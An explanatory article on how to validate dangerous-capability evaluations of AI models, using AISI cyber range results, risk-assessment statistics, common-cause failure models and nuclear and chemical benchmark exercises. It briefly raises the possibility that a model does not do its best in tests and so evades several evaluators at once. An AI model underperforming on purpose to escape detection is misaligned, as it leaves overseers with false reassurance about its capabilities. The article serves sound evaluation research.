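# Validating dangerous-capability evaluations of AI when real incidents are few

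## What a dangerous-capability evaluation claims and why incidents rarely test it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Most of these tests concern cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, or AI systems that carry out AI research on their own. The evaluator sets the model tasks in one of these fields, records how well it does and draws a conclusion about danger. Validation means gathering evidence that the conclusion is right. Most measuring instruments are validated by comparing their readings with known outcomes. But dangerous-capability evaluations concern catastrophes that have seldom or never happened, so evaluators must find much of their evidence elsewhere.

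### Who runs the tests and what depends on them

Developers test their own models before release. Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and outside firms, such as the security company Irregular, also test models. All three kinds of evaluator tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026.

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes common evaluation methods, which differ a good deal in the resources they require. The least demanding method is to compare a new model's scores with those of an older model that the developer already judged safe enough to release. If the new model scores higher, evaluators can test whether it supplies a skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as a laboratory technique that a novice would lack. The most demanding method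 is to simulate a large part of an attack from end to end, with and without the model. The difference between the two results is the uplift, which is how much using the model improves a person's performance.

Developers tie evaluation results to decisions through published safety frameworks, which name capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out this level for Astra because of the model's strong results in preliminary evaluations. Before the release, OpenAI combined automated benchmarks with expert assessments and described how it was preparing to safely release a model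 with capabilities of that order. Governments act on the results too. After AISI's tests of December 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

### From a score to a probability of harm

Those December tests used Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated computer network that serves as a target). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI did not plant an attack route in it. The model started on a machine with network access but no login credentials, and had to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password from the research part of the network. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6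 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Inferring danger from those runs takes three steps: from the score to a general capability, from the capability to its usefulness for an attacker, and from usefulness to a probability of harm.

AISI measured the score directly, with some sampling error. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed in all twelve runs in about one set out of twenty, so at 95% confidence, GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network and from this starting point is above 78%.

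Inferring a model's capability from its score requires assumptions as well as measurement. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a success sets a lower bound, since the model can do at least that much. They add that a score supports statistical predictions only about further tasks from the same set, and real targets don't come from that set. The simulated network Zero Energy was easier to attack than a real company's network in several ways. It had automated protection on its machines but no security team answering alarms. AISI had switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly in the simulation. A fault in the router's configuration also let the models pose as machines inside the network and skip the first stage of the break-in. However, the NCSC's Peter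 Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also warned against taking the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

Failure on a task supports a much weaker conclusion than success. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI cautioned in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT section of the simulation. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported that by mid-May the model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Anyone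 who took the April failure as proof of inability risked false reassurance, which is a finding that a dangerous capability is absent when it is present.

This evaluation assumes that the models would be useful to an attacker. AISI did not measure how much they would help a human, and it ran them with their safeguards disabled. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying that a real attacker would still have to get into the network and then avoid or outpace any security team watching it. How much the model adds also depends on who is using it. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* notes that a novice, a criminal organisation and a state start with different skills and resources, so the same model fills a different gap for each. The $168 cost is some evidence of usefulness, since almost any attacker could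 pay it, but it does not measure uplift.

The last inference needs quantities that no test of a model can supply. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, set them out as a product:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

A score on a cyber range bears most directly on the third factor. Murray and colleagues estimated a baseline without AI from threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. To estimate the effect of AI, they asked experts, and language models playing experts, to translate benchmark scores into changes in each factor. The nine human experts worked on one of the nine attack scenarios and disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues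 advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), examined one link of this kind. It showed cybersecurity experts five hacking puzzles of rising difficulty from the Cybench benchmark. For each one, it asked how likely a criminal group would be to build and deploy working malware if that puzzle were the hardest the group's AI model could solve. The experts started from professional forecasters' estimate of 25% without AI. They arrived at 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the whole benchmark. Seven experts answered every question, and the team discarded the answers of two who had misread the question. The models' scores are measured against known solutions, but the 40–65% is an opinion about what those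 scores mean, and nobody has yet had a way to check it.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

Other industries have long estimated harm by breaking it into factors and multiplying them. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which many engineers call quantitative risk analysis, estimates the frequency and size of accidents by splitting them into chains of events and giving each event a probability. Nuclear engineers adopted it because the accidents that concerned them were too rare for a count to give a reliable frequency, and it attracts AI evaluators for the same reason.

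Its basic tool is the event tree. Take a chemical plant where a pipe leaks on average once in a hundred years, a frequency of 0.01 a year. An automatic valve should then shut off the flow, and it fails once in 50 demands (0.02). If the valve fails, operators should close the line by hand, and they fail one time in ten (0.1). The tree has three ends:

| What happens after the leak | Calculation | Frequency per year |
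|---|---|---|
| The valve stops it | 0.01 × 0.98 | 0.0098 |
| The valve fails, the operators stop it | 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.9 | 0.00018 |
| Both fail and the plant releases gas | 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.1 | 0.00002 |

The analysis estimates one release every 50,000 years. Engineers can check some of the inputs, for example by opening and closing the valve a few thousand times and counting failures. The operators' one-in-ten chance of failure is harder to check because it describes people in an emergency that few of them have met, so analysts usually rely on judgement. The multiplication also assumes that the operators are no more likely to fail when whatever disabled the valve affects them too. If a power cut disables the valve and blacks out the control room, the operators' chance of failure may be close to one. If every valve failure were of that kind, the release frequency would be about 0.0002 a year,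 ten times the first figure. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several supposedly separate safeguards fail for one reason.

### What a quiet record can bound

Critics can fault an estimate like one in 50,000 years, or a claim that a model poses a serious cyber risk, on two grounds: reliability and validity. Reliability is how closely repeated assessments agree, whether the same team or different teams make them. Validity is how well an assessment matches what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that reads three kilos heavy every morning is reliable but invalid. AI evaluators can struggle even with reliability. AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed an earlier range, The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and in 6 of 10 in May. Even if the model and set-up had stayed the same and the true success rate had been 45% both times, a gap at least that wide would occur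 by chance about a quarter of the time with so few runs.

Checking the validity of assessments requires a reference value, an independently measured outcome to score them against. Reference values exist for some claims about AI. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy test and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Test runs proved the prediction wrong before the end of the year. But that prediction was about a test score. For predictions about severe harm, the obvious reference value is the record of real incidents, which is nearly empty.

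A record with no accidents is strong evidence of a very low accident rate only if the record is very long. If accidents arrive independently at a constant rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−rn). Setting this chance to 5% and solving for r gives the highest rate reasonably consistent with the record, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound. It is 2.996/n, or about 3/n. After 40 years without an accident, the bound is 0.075 a year, or roughly one accident every 13 years. Lowering it to one in 10,000 a year would take 30,000 years without an accident.

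The bound is a ceiling. Below it, the record hardly distinguishes one rate from another:

| True yearly rate | Chance of 40 years without an accident |
|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.99996 |
| One in 10,000 | 0.996 |
| One in 1,000 | 0.961 |
| One in 100 | 0.670 |
| 0.075 | 0.050 |

The first two rates differ by a factor of a hundred, which could determine whether a regulator grants a licence or orders a shutdown. Yet after 40 years without an accident, someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would give the lower one a probability of only 50.1%.

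Industries with many similar installations can bound the incident rate more tightly by pooling their records. Five hundred plants of one type over 40 years amount to 20,000 plant-years, and a record with no incidents over that span would bound the rate at 0.00015 per plant per year. AI evaluators can rarely pool records this way, because there are not five hundred separate societies in which to observe a society-wide catastrophe. The rate also changes as models become more capable, so years without incidents under weaker models are poor evidence about current ones. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

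Some people still treat the absence of incidents as evidence against warnings about AI. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, cites sceptics who doubted Anthropic's alarm over Mythos Preview because GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet GPT-5.5's launch led to no cyber catastrophe. By the same formula, three months without a catastrophe give an upper bound of 12 a year. That refutes a forecast of one a week, but not more moderate warnings. A year can also pass without a catastrophe because the model is weak, because safeguards work, because few capable people want to cause harm, or by luck. Only the first would mean that a test was wrong to find a dangerous capability. The incidents in 2025 and 2026 provide evidence about some links in the chain, but there were few of them.

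### Routes to validation

Risk analysts have faced this difficulty for decades. Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017), in *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, reviewed the literature and found far less research on whether such analyses are valid than their wide use in industry would warrant. *Validation of Dynamic Risk Analysis Supporting Integrated Operations Across Systems* (2019), which draws on that review and on earlier work by Suokas, lists three ways to validate a risk analysis: comparison with operating experience, a parallel analysis of the same installation, and peer review by technical experts. It then applies them to a method for tracking risk on oil and gas installations.

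The 2019 study searched accident databases, including near misses, for events that analysts using the method should have foreseen. Such a search tests whether the analysts considered the right scenarios and causes, and a few events can be enough to expose a missing one. It cannot show whether a frequency of one in 50,000 is right. AI evaluators can use their few incidents in the same limited way. For individual links, they can also use stand-in data, meaning outcomes from simulators, field trials or controlled trials. Zero Energy is itself a stand-in for a company's network, and a trial that gives a model to one group of novices but not to another can measure the uplift that AISI left out.

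Peer review is already common among AI evaluators. Murray and colleagues had an expert check each set of baseline figures for the nine cyber scenarios. The NCSC helped review Zero Energy's security architecture, but the range still went into use with a router fault that gave the models a better start than AISI intended. Goerlandt and colleagues observe that peer review relies on reviewers' personal experience, which is limited when the event in question has never happened. Reviewers also need to know what to look for. Rob Alexander, a computer scientist at the University of York, and his co-authors point out that defenders of quantitative risk assessment like to distinguish good analyses from bad ones, but that this is of little use without a robust way to find the flaws in a particular analysis. They compiled a catalogue of known flaws to help reviewers find them.

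Parallel analysis requires a second team to analyse the same system, but it doesn't require any accidents. In AI, several teams often test the same model already. For example, OpenAI, AISI and Irregular each tested GPT-6 Astra with different tasks and tools. According to Goerlandt and colleagues, parallel analysis is mainly useful for checking how much an analysis covers and how reliable its results are. Agreement between two teams does not prove that they are right, because both may have made the same mistake.

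## What agreement between evaluators can and cannot show

Wide disagreement between teams can show that their method is inaccurate, but agreement doesn't prove them right. Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) make this argument about quantitative risk analysis in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, writing that studies of reliability can "rebut (but not confirm)" a claim of accuracy. An accurate method has to be precise, because an estimate is no use if the true value could lie anywhere in a very wide band. A precise method has to be reliable, meaning that different teams using it get similar results. Widely different results therefore show that the method isn't accurate, while similar results show only that it meets one necessary condition for accuracy.

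The size of a disagreement limits how accurate the method can be. Suppose two teams estimate the frequency of the same accident and one estimate is 1,000 times the other. At least one team must be wrong by a factor of about 32 or more, because even if the true frequency is midway between the estimates on a logarithmic scale, each is off by the square root of 1,000. Rae and colleagues cite exercises in which gaps of this size were common, even though the teams had the same data. Agreement does not show how accurate the method is, because two teams that both estimate one accident in 100,000 years could both be wrong by a factor of ten or ten thousand.

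How much error matters depends on the decision. Rae and colleagues give the example of an aircraft system that may have at most one dangerous fault per million flight hours. If analysts estimate 0.8 faults, an error of more than 0.2 could hide a breach of the limit. By contrast, a US study of five reactors estimated the risk of early death at two of them to be a tenth of the target, so those estimates could have been several times too low and the two reactors would still have met it. Likewise, if two AI evaluators measure success rates of 40% and 60%, their disagreement matters only if a decision depends on a threshold between those rates.

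If competent teams apply the same method and get widely different numbers, the method does not give every such team accurate numbers, though one of them may still be right. Rae and colleagues suggest that several analyses with wildly different totals could still each reveal something useful about safety, and that hiring analysts with different backgrounds might be a cost-effective way to learn about a system.

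### What an estimate is supposed to match

Aven and Heide (2009), in *Reliability and validity of risk analysis*, point out that reliability and validity mean different things depending on how analysts understand probability. On a relative-frequency view, the probability of an accident is how often it would happen at the plant in the long run, and a valid estimate is close to that true risk. On a Bayesian view, a probability expresses the analyst's uncertainty. One of Aven and Heide's criteria for validity, as Rae and colleagues report it, is that the assigned probabilities adequately describe the assessor's uncertainty.

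Under that Bayesian criterion, one team can put the probability of an accident at 1% and another at 20%, and both estimates can be valid if the teams know different things. Their disagreement doesn't show that either estimate is wrong, and agreement might only have meant that they had read the same reports. Most expert estimates of AI risk are of this kind, including those that cybersecurity experts based on the Cybench puzzles. By contrast, a finding that a model lacks a capability is a claim about the model, so if one evaluator reports the capability present and another reports it absent, at least one of them is wrong.

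In the *Conclusions* chapter of *Quantitative Risk Assessment*, Aven (2012) reports that risk assessments do not in general meet the criteria of reliability and validity, though some do under certain conditions, depending on their aim. His case studies covered accident data, the siting of a liquefied natural gas plant and the design of a safety system. *On the validation of risk analysis*, a commentary on Aven and Heide, argues that validation depends heavily on the mental model an expert uses to assign probabilities, especially for rare and severe accidents. If so, several experts trained on the same mental model may tell us little more than one of them would.

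### What several findings of absence are worth

Bayes' rule puts a number on how much they add. Suppose that an AI model has a 30% chance of having some dangerous capability before anyone tests it. Each evaluator misses a real capability 20% of the time, and none of them ever reports a capability that the model lacks. If all n evaluators report that the capability is absent, the probability that the model has it anyway is

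0.3 × M / (0.3 × M + 0.7)

where M is the chance that all n evaluators miss a capability that is present. The 0.7 is the chance that the model lacks the capability, in which case every evaluator reports so.

With one evaluator, M is 0.2 and the formula gives 0.06/0.76, or 7.9%. With three evaluators whose errors are independent, M is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 and the probability falls to 0.3%.

Now suppose that half of each evaluator's miss rate comes from one shared assumption, such as that the model does its best in tests. When the capability is present, the assumption is false 10% of the time, and then every evaluator misses the capability. In the other 90% of cases each evaluator misses it independently with a probability of one in nine. Each evaluator's total miss rate is still 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2, so nobody who looked at a single evaluator would notice a difference. But for three evaluators,

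M = 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ = 0.101

and the probability that the model has the capability is 4.2%. Further evaluators shrink only the second term. M never falls below 0.1, so the probability never falls below 0.03/0.73, or 4.1%.

| Share of the miss rate due to the shared assumption | After one finding of absence | After three | After any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 0.3% | approaches 0 |
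| One tenth | 7.9% | 1.1% | at least 0.8% |
| Half | 7.9% | 4.2% | at least 4.1% |
| All | 7.9% | 7.9% | 7.9% |

Two evaluators with no shared source of error would bring the probability down to 1.7%, so they would provide more reassurance than a hundred evaluators who got half of their miss rate from one assumption. Three evaluators who relied on that assumption left the probability at 4.2%. If a fourth who also relies on it finds the capability absent, the probability falls to 4.1%. If the fourth has the same 20% miss rate but doesn't rely on the assumption, the same finding lowers the probability to 0.9%.

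The inputs are invented, and a different prior would change all of these percentages but not how far the evidence can move the odds. Each independent finding cuts the odds that the capability is present to a fifth, while evaluators who share the assumption can together cut them to a tenth at most, however many there are.

The example also shows why evaluators shouldn't settle disagreements by majority vote. If there are no false alarms, one finding that the capability is present outweighs any number of findings that it is absent. Real tests can produce false alarms, for instance when a simulation is easier than its designers intended, as Zero Energy was. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the probability that the capability is present after one finding of absence would rise only from 7.9% to 8.3%, but someone would have to check a lone positive result before relying on it.

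### The beta factor

PRA engineers have long used nearly the same arithmetic for backup equipment. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause shared by its whole group. In the beta-factor model, such a cause makes every component in the group fail at once. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page from an engineering-software company, describes this as the most basic model of common-cause failure.

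If two shut-off valves each fail once in 50 demands and their failures are independent, both fail once in 2,500 demands, a probability of 0.0004. If β, the share of each valve's failures that come from a common cause, is 0.1, the probability that this cause disables both valves is 0.002. The total probability that both fail is then about 0.0023, nearly six times the first figure. With a third valve, the probability that all three fail is still about 0.0020, because the common cause disables that one too.

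The example with the shared assumption is a beta-factor model with evaluators as the components and a β of 0.5. PTC describes a slightly simpler version, which ignores the chance that several components fail independently at the same time. For three evaluators, that version would give 4.1% instead of 4.2%.

Engineers look for common causes of failure in what components share, such as their design, installation, maintenance or environment. For AI evaluators, the equivalents would include the tasks, the software that runs the model and the method of elicitation. A shared feature may affect only some evaluators. For example, a weak prompt might mislead two out of three. More detailed reliability models allow for this by assigning separate probabilities to two components failing together, three failing together, and so on. In some models of coincident software failures, certain problems are also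 harder than others for every team. Under models like these, adding evaluators can help more than the beta factor implies.

### The effective number of evaluators

Many evaluators report a quantity, such as a success rate, rather than a yes or no. The usual measure of dependence is then r, the correlation between their errors. When r is 0, one evaluator's error doesn't help predict another's, and when r is 1, they all make the same error.

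Suppose n evaluators are equally accurate, each with an error variance of s², and every pair has the same correlation r. The variance of their average is s² × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. If their errors were independent, an average of k evaluators would have a variance of s²/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the effective number of evaluators:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, k approaches 1/r.

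| Correlation r | Three evaluators count as | Ten count as | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this problem more generally, especially for normally distributed errors. They found that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, and derived bounds on how precise the combined information can be.

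Evaluators' estimates can be correlated even if no one has made a mistake. *Combining Overlapping Information* analyses experts whose opinions are dependent because they share some information. For example, if two evaluators each average the results of ten equally informative test runs, and five of those runs are the same, the correlation between their errors is 0.5. The average of their two figures is then as informative as 13.3 separate runs, not 20. If they published the individual runs, a reader could count each one once and use the information from all 15.

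The effective number is less suited to unanimous yes-or-no findings. In the example with the shared assumption, the correlation between two evaluators' misses is 0.44, so the formula gives an effective number of 1.6 for three evaluators and at most 2.25 for any number of them. By Bayes' rule, however, three findings of absence shift the odds only as much as 1.4 independent ones would, and adding more evaluators leaves that figure at 1.4. The formula measures the precision of an average, but false reassurance depends on the chance that all the evaluators are wrong together, which the correlation between pairs doesn't determine.

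### When varied evidence confirms more

Philosophers have debated the value of agreement as robustness and as the variety-of-evidence thesis. The thesis holds that, other things being equal, varied evidence supports a hypothesis better than more evidence of the same kind. One argument for it, from William Wimsatt, multiplies probabilities as above for independent evaluators. If each of n methods independently goes wrong with probability p, the chance that they all go wrong is pⁿ, which shrinks as methods are added.

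Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, found exceptions to the thesis. In their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, which gives positive reports at a fixed rate regardless of the truth. In one case, a hypothesis has a 50% prior probability, and its prediction holds 90% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10% if it is false. Each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and a randomiser reports positively 20% of the time. Two positive reports from separate instruments raise the probability of the hypothesis to 77%, but two from the same instrument raise it to 80%. A randomiser would seldom give two positive reports in a row, so getting two makes it more likely that the instrument is reliable, which in this case outweighs the loss of independence.

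This exception hardly applies to findings that a dangerous capability is absent. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, separate instruments are better whenever

2 × (1 − a) × (1 − c) < 1

where a is the rate at which a randomiser gives the report in question and c is the chance that an instrument is reliable. When a capability evaluation breaks, the usual result is that the model fails, because a tool didn't work or a prompt was poor. A broken evaluation therefore reports absence nearly every time. That puts a close to 1 and the left side close to 0, so a separate evaluator is worth more than a repeat by the same one.

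Another of Bovens and Hartmann's results, more useful to evaluators, is that a second positive report from the same instrument, about a different prediction, can lower confidence in the hypothesis. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model has or lacks a capability, and equally likely that the test set-up works or is broken. With a working set-up, a model that lacks the capability fails an easy task 30% of the time, and a model that has it fails 10% of the time. With a broken set-up, either model fails 90% of the time. If the model fails one easy task, the probability that it lacks the capability rises from 50% to 55%. If it fails a second, the probability falls to 52%, because the second failure is further evidence that the set-up is broken.

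The main objection to Bovens and Hartmann is that they model an unreliable source as a randomiser. Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, treated unreliable sources as systematically biased instead, and found that fully independent sources then do confirm more than fully dependent ones. Systematic bias better describes an evaluation that misses a capability every time because its elicitation is too weak. Yet when Claveau allowed for degrees of independence, more independence still did not always mean stronger confirmation. According to Claveau and Grenier, the variety-of-evidence thesis fails in that model only when the sources are very likely to be unreliable. The exception therefore matters mainly to someone who thinks that most capability evaluations are badly flawed.

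### Which differences between tests matter

Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that probabilistic independence is the wrong way to define useful variety in evidence. His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains from one plant moving in water. He tried pollen from other plants, which ruled out the peculiar shape of the first grains as the cause. He then tried inorganic particles, which ruled out a vital force in living matter. These experiments were far from independent, because they had almost everything in common except the particles, and a fault in the way Brown suspended the particles could have spoiled all of them. They were valuable because each new one eliminated a rival explanation that the earlier ones had not ruled out.

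On this account, a new test adds useful variety if we would expect the same result again under the favoured hypothesis but a different one under some rival that hasn't been ruled out. For example, Claude Mythos Preview's early failure on Cooling Tower could have meant that it couldn't attack industrial control systems, or only that it had got stuck before reaching them. Starting the model inside the control network would have distinguished these explanations, even with the same staff and software, whereas having a second institute run the same simulation with different staff would not.

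Schupbach's account is weaker when the results come from models of a system rather than from experiments on it, a limit that Harris (2025) examines in *Robustness Reexamined*. When Brown changed the particles, he made a new observation of nature, but when a modeller replaces one unrealistic assumption with another, the new result follows from the equations and may reveal more about them than about the world. Schupbach himself notes that Odenbaugh and Alexandrova, writing about economics, think agreement between models can help discover hypotheses but not justify them. Capability evaluations fall between experiments and models. The evaluator observes a real AI model, but in a simulated network or laboratory task, and every simulation might leave out the same feature of a real target. Elimination also works only on rival explanations that somebody has thought of. Ruling out weak prompts, missing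 tools and short time limits does not change how probable an unconsidered explanation is relative to those that remain.

### Agreement between climate models

Climate science is the best-known case in which the agreeing sources share assumptions. Schupbach cites a survey of six leading climate journals that found 118 articles whose authors were more confident because models agreed. In *When Climate Models Agree*, Parker (2011) examined whether agreement on a prediction makes it likely to be true, whether it should significantly increase scientists' confidence, and whether it makes their claim to have evidence more secure. She concluded that the arguments she considered did not establish any of these for the climate models of the time. One reason is that the models leave out some processes that may be relevant and share risky simplifications of others.

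Dethier makes the most direct objection in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*. He argues that agreement can support a hypothesis even when the sources have much in common, provided that the hypothesis and its alternative exclude each other. Each source must be more likely to give the agreed answer if that answer is true than if it is false, but the sources need to differ only a little. To get the combined strength of the evidence, Dethier multiplies the strengths of the individual findings and adjusts for how much more alike the findings are under one hypothesis than under the other.

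Capability evaluations often satisfy these conditions, because "present" and "absent" exclude each other. In the earlier example, a finding of absence is five times as likely if the capability is absent as if it is present. Three independent findings would have a combined strength of 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. The shared assumption makes it 12.7 times as likely that all three evaluators miss the capability as it would be if their errors were independent, which reduces the combined strength to 125/12.7, or 9.9. Dethier is right that the agreement still counts as evidence, but much of Parker's caution still applies, because the second and third findings together only double the strength of the first. If the evaluators shared all of their sources of error, those two findings would add nothing.

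Agreement is less useful when the competing hypotheses overlap. Dethier's example is climate sensitivity, the warming that would follow from a doubling of carbon dioxide. If every climate model gives a value between 1.5 and 4.5°C, that may support the claim that the true value lies in that range rather than outside it. But the agreement doesn't help us choose between that range and one of 2 to 5°C. Evaluators who estimate uplift have the same problem. Suppose three of them find that an AI model raises a novice's chance of success by two or three percentage points. Their estimates are below both five points and ten, so their agreement doesn't show which of these a regulator should use as the upper limit.

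### Why agreement does not reveal the correlation

All of these calculations depend on how strongly the evaluators' errors are correlated, and nobody can work that out from the evaluators' results without a reference value. We would expect high agreement if the evaluators were independent and accurate, but also if they were all making the same mistake.

Suppose that two evaluators test 1,000 AI models for a dangerous capability, again with no false alarms. Both find it in 192 models, only one of them finds it in 96, and neither finds it in 712. At least two different situations would produce exactly these results:

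| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Models that have the capability | 300 | 400 |
| Each evaluator's miss rate | 20% | 40% |
| Correlation between misses | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both evaluators find it | 192 | 192 |
| Only one finds it | 96 | 96 |
| Neither finds it | 712 | 712 |
| Models with the capability that both evaluators miss | 12 | 112 |

The two evaluators agree on 904 of 1,000 models whether their errors are independent or correlated. Of the models that both cleared, 1.7% are dangerous if the errors are independent and 15.7% if they are correlated. The results are compatible with any correlation from −0.2 to 0.74, depending on how many of the 1,000 models have the capability.

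Adding evaluators doesn't settle whether they agree because they are right or because they share the same errors. A third evaluator provides more data but also adds more ways for errors to coincide, so the results cannot determine all the unknowns unless we assume something about how the errors are related. Engineers can estimate β, the fraction of valve failures that have a shared cause, because a valve that fails on demand is visibly broken and they can count how often others failed with it. Evaluation records, by contrast, look the same whether every evaluator missed a capability or the model never had it.

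A modest set of reference values would distinguish independent errors from correlated ones. Suppose someone could establish, without relying on the evaluators, whether 50 of the 712 cleared models had the capability. They would expect to find about one dangerous model if the errors were independent and about eight if the correlation was 0.5.

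## Nuclear and chemical risk analyses of the same plant by different teams

Since the 1980s, nuclear and chemical engineers have tested their risk analysis methods by having different teams analyze the same plant, in what they call benchmark exercises. (An AI benchmark such as Cybench is instead a fixed set of test tasks.) No reference value exists for the accidents the teams analyze, so an exercise can show how far the teams disagree and why, but not which of them is right.

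### How a benchmark exercise works

The organisers choose a plant and give every team the same documents about its equipment, operation and surroundings. The teams may also visit the site and ask the staff questions. Working alone, each team then lists possible accidents, estimates how often each would happen and how much harm it would do, and sends its results to the organisers.

The final figures are rarely enough to show why the teams disagree, because each figure depends on many choices. The organisers therefore have every team analyse a few of the same accidents, and compare the inputs as well as the results. In the last stage, the case studies, they fix some of the inputs and ask the teams to calculate again. If the results converge, the teams' different values for those inputs caused part of the disagreement. Any remaining disagreement comes from the methods or from inputs the organisers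 left free.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) ran four nuclear exercises that each covered one part of a risk analysis. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) lists them as system reliability, common-cause failure, human reliability, and the modelling and quantification of event sequences. In the earlier example of a leaking pipe at a chemical plant, these correspond to the chance that the shut-off valve fails, the chance that a power cut stops both the valve and the operators from closing the line, the chance that the operators fail to close it, and the event tree that combines them. Teams that analyse only one part have fewer opportunities to diverge, so their differences are easier to trace.

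In a 1986 paper on a system reliability exercise, Aniello Amendola of the JRC found that the error range each team stated was much narrower than the spread between the teams' best estimates (cited in Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002, *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*). If each range is centred on the team's best estimate, the ranges of the highest and lowest teams cannot overlap, so at least one of them must miss the true value. A team's error range usually covers the scatter in the data it used, but not the chance that another competent team would have chosen different data or modelled the system differently. A reader with only one analysis cannot tell how large that chance is.

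### Seven teams and one ammonia store

From 1988 to 1990 the JRC coordinated an exercise on major chemical hazards with 11 teams. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000), in *ASSURANCE*, report that the results differed very widely and that the organisers could not analyse why in enough detail. The JRC and Denmark's Risø National Laboratory designed the next exercise, also called ASSURANCE, to find the sources of these differences. It ran from May 1998 to April 2001.

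Seven teams, including the consultancy Det Norske Veritas, Britain's Health and Safety Executive and the Dutch research institute TNO, analysed a real store that supplied ammonia to a fertiliser plant. One refrigerated tank held up to 15,000 tonnes at −33°C, and ten pressurised tanks held up to 100 tonnes each. Ammonia arrived by ship, truck and pipeline. The owners wanted the plant to remain anonymous, so the organisers invented its surroundings and weather, and placed more people near it than lived there. The teams read the documents, visited for two days and sent in questions, and the organisers shared the answers with all the teams. The teams agreed on common assumptions for any questions still open.

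The teams first identified possible accidents, using different methods. Some started from a release of ammonia and worked back to its causes, some asked what would happen if each device failed, and some used checklists. Their lists differed a good deal in detail, but Lauridsen and colleagues report that every team found the most important accidents. The teams used words such as "likely" and "catastrophic" to mean different things, which caused trouble later.

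The teams then agreed to analyse the same eleven accidents, although some left out one or two. Six teams estimated frequencies. The seventh, whose list had supplied the eleven accidents, only counted how many independent failures each accident would require. Estimates for the rupture of one 10-inch pipe ranged from 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ a year (once in 50 million years) to 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ a year (once in 2,500 years).

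### Tracing a difference to its cause

A simple estimate of how often a pipe ruptures multiplies its length by a rupture rate per metre and by the share of the year in which it is in use. The assumptions that Lauridsen and colleagues collected make it possible to redo the sum for two of the teams:

| 10-inch pipe | Team with the lowest estimate | Another team |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 100 m | 900 m |
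| Ruptures per metre per year | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Hours in use per year | 20 | 8,760 (all year) |
| Product | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Frequency the team reported | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |

The reported frequencies differ by a factor of 8,500. Differences in the hours of use account for a factor of 438, differences in length for a factor of 9, and differences in the rupture rate for a factor of only 2. Plant staff could have provided the correct hours and length. The team with the highest estimate also included external impacts, such as a collision, which made up most of its figure.

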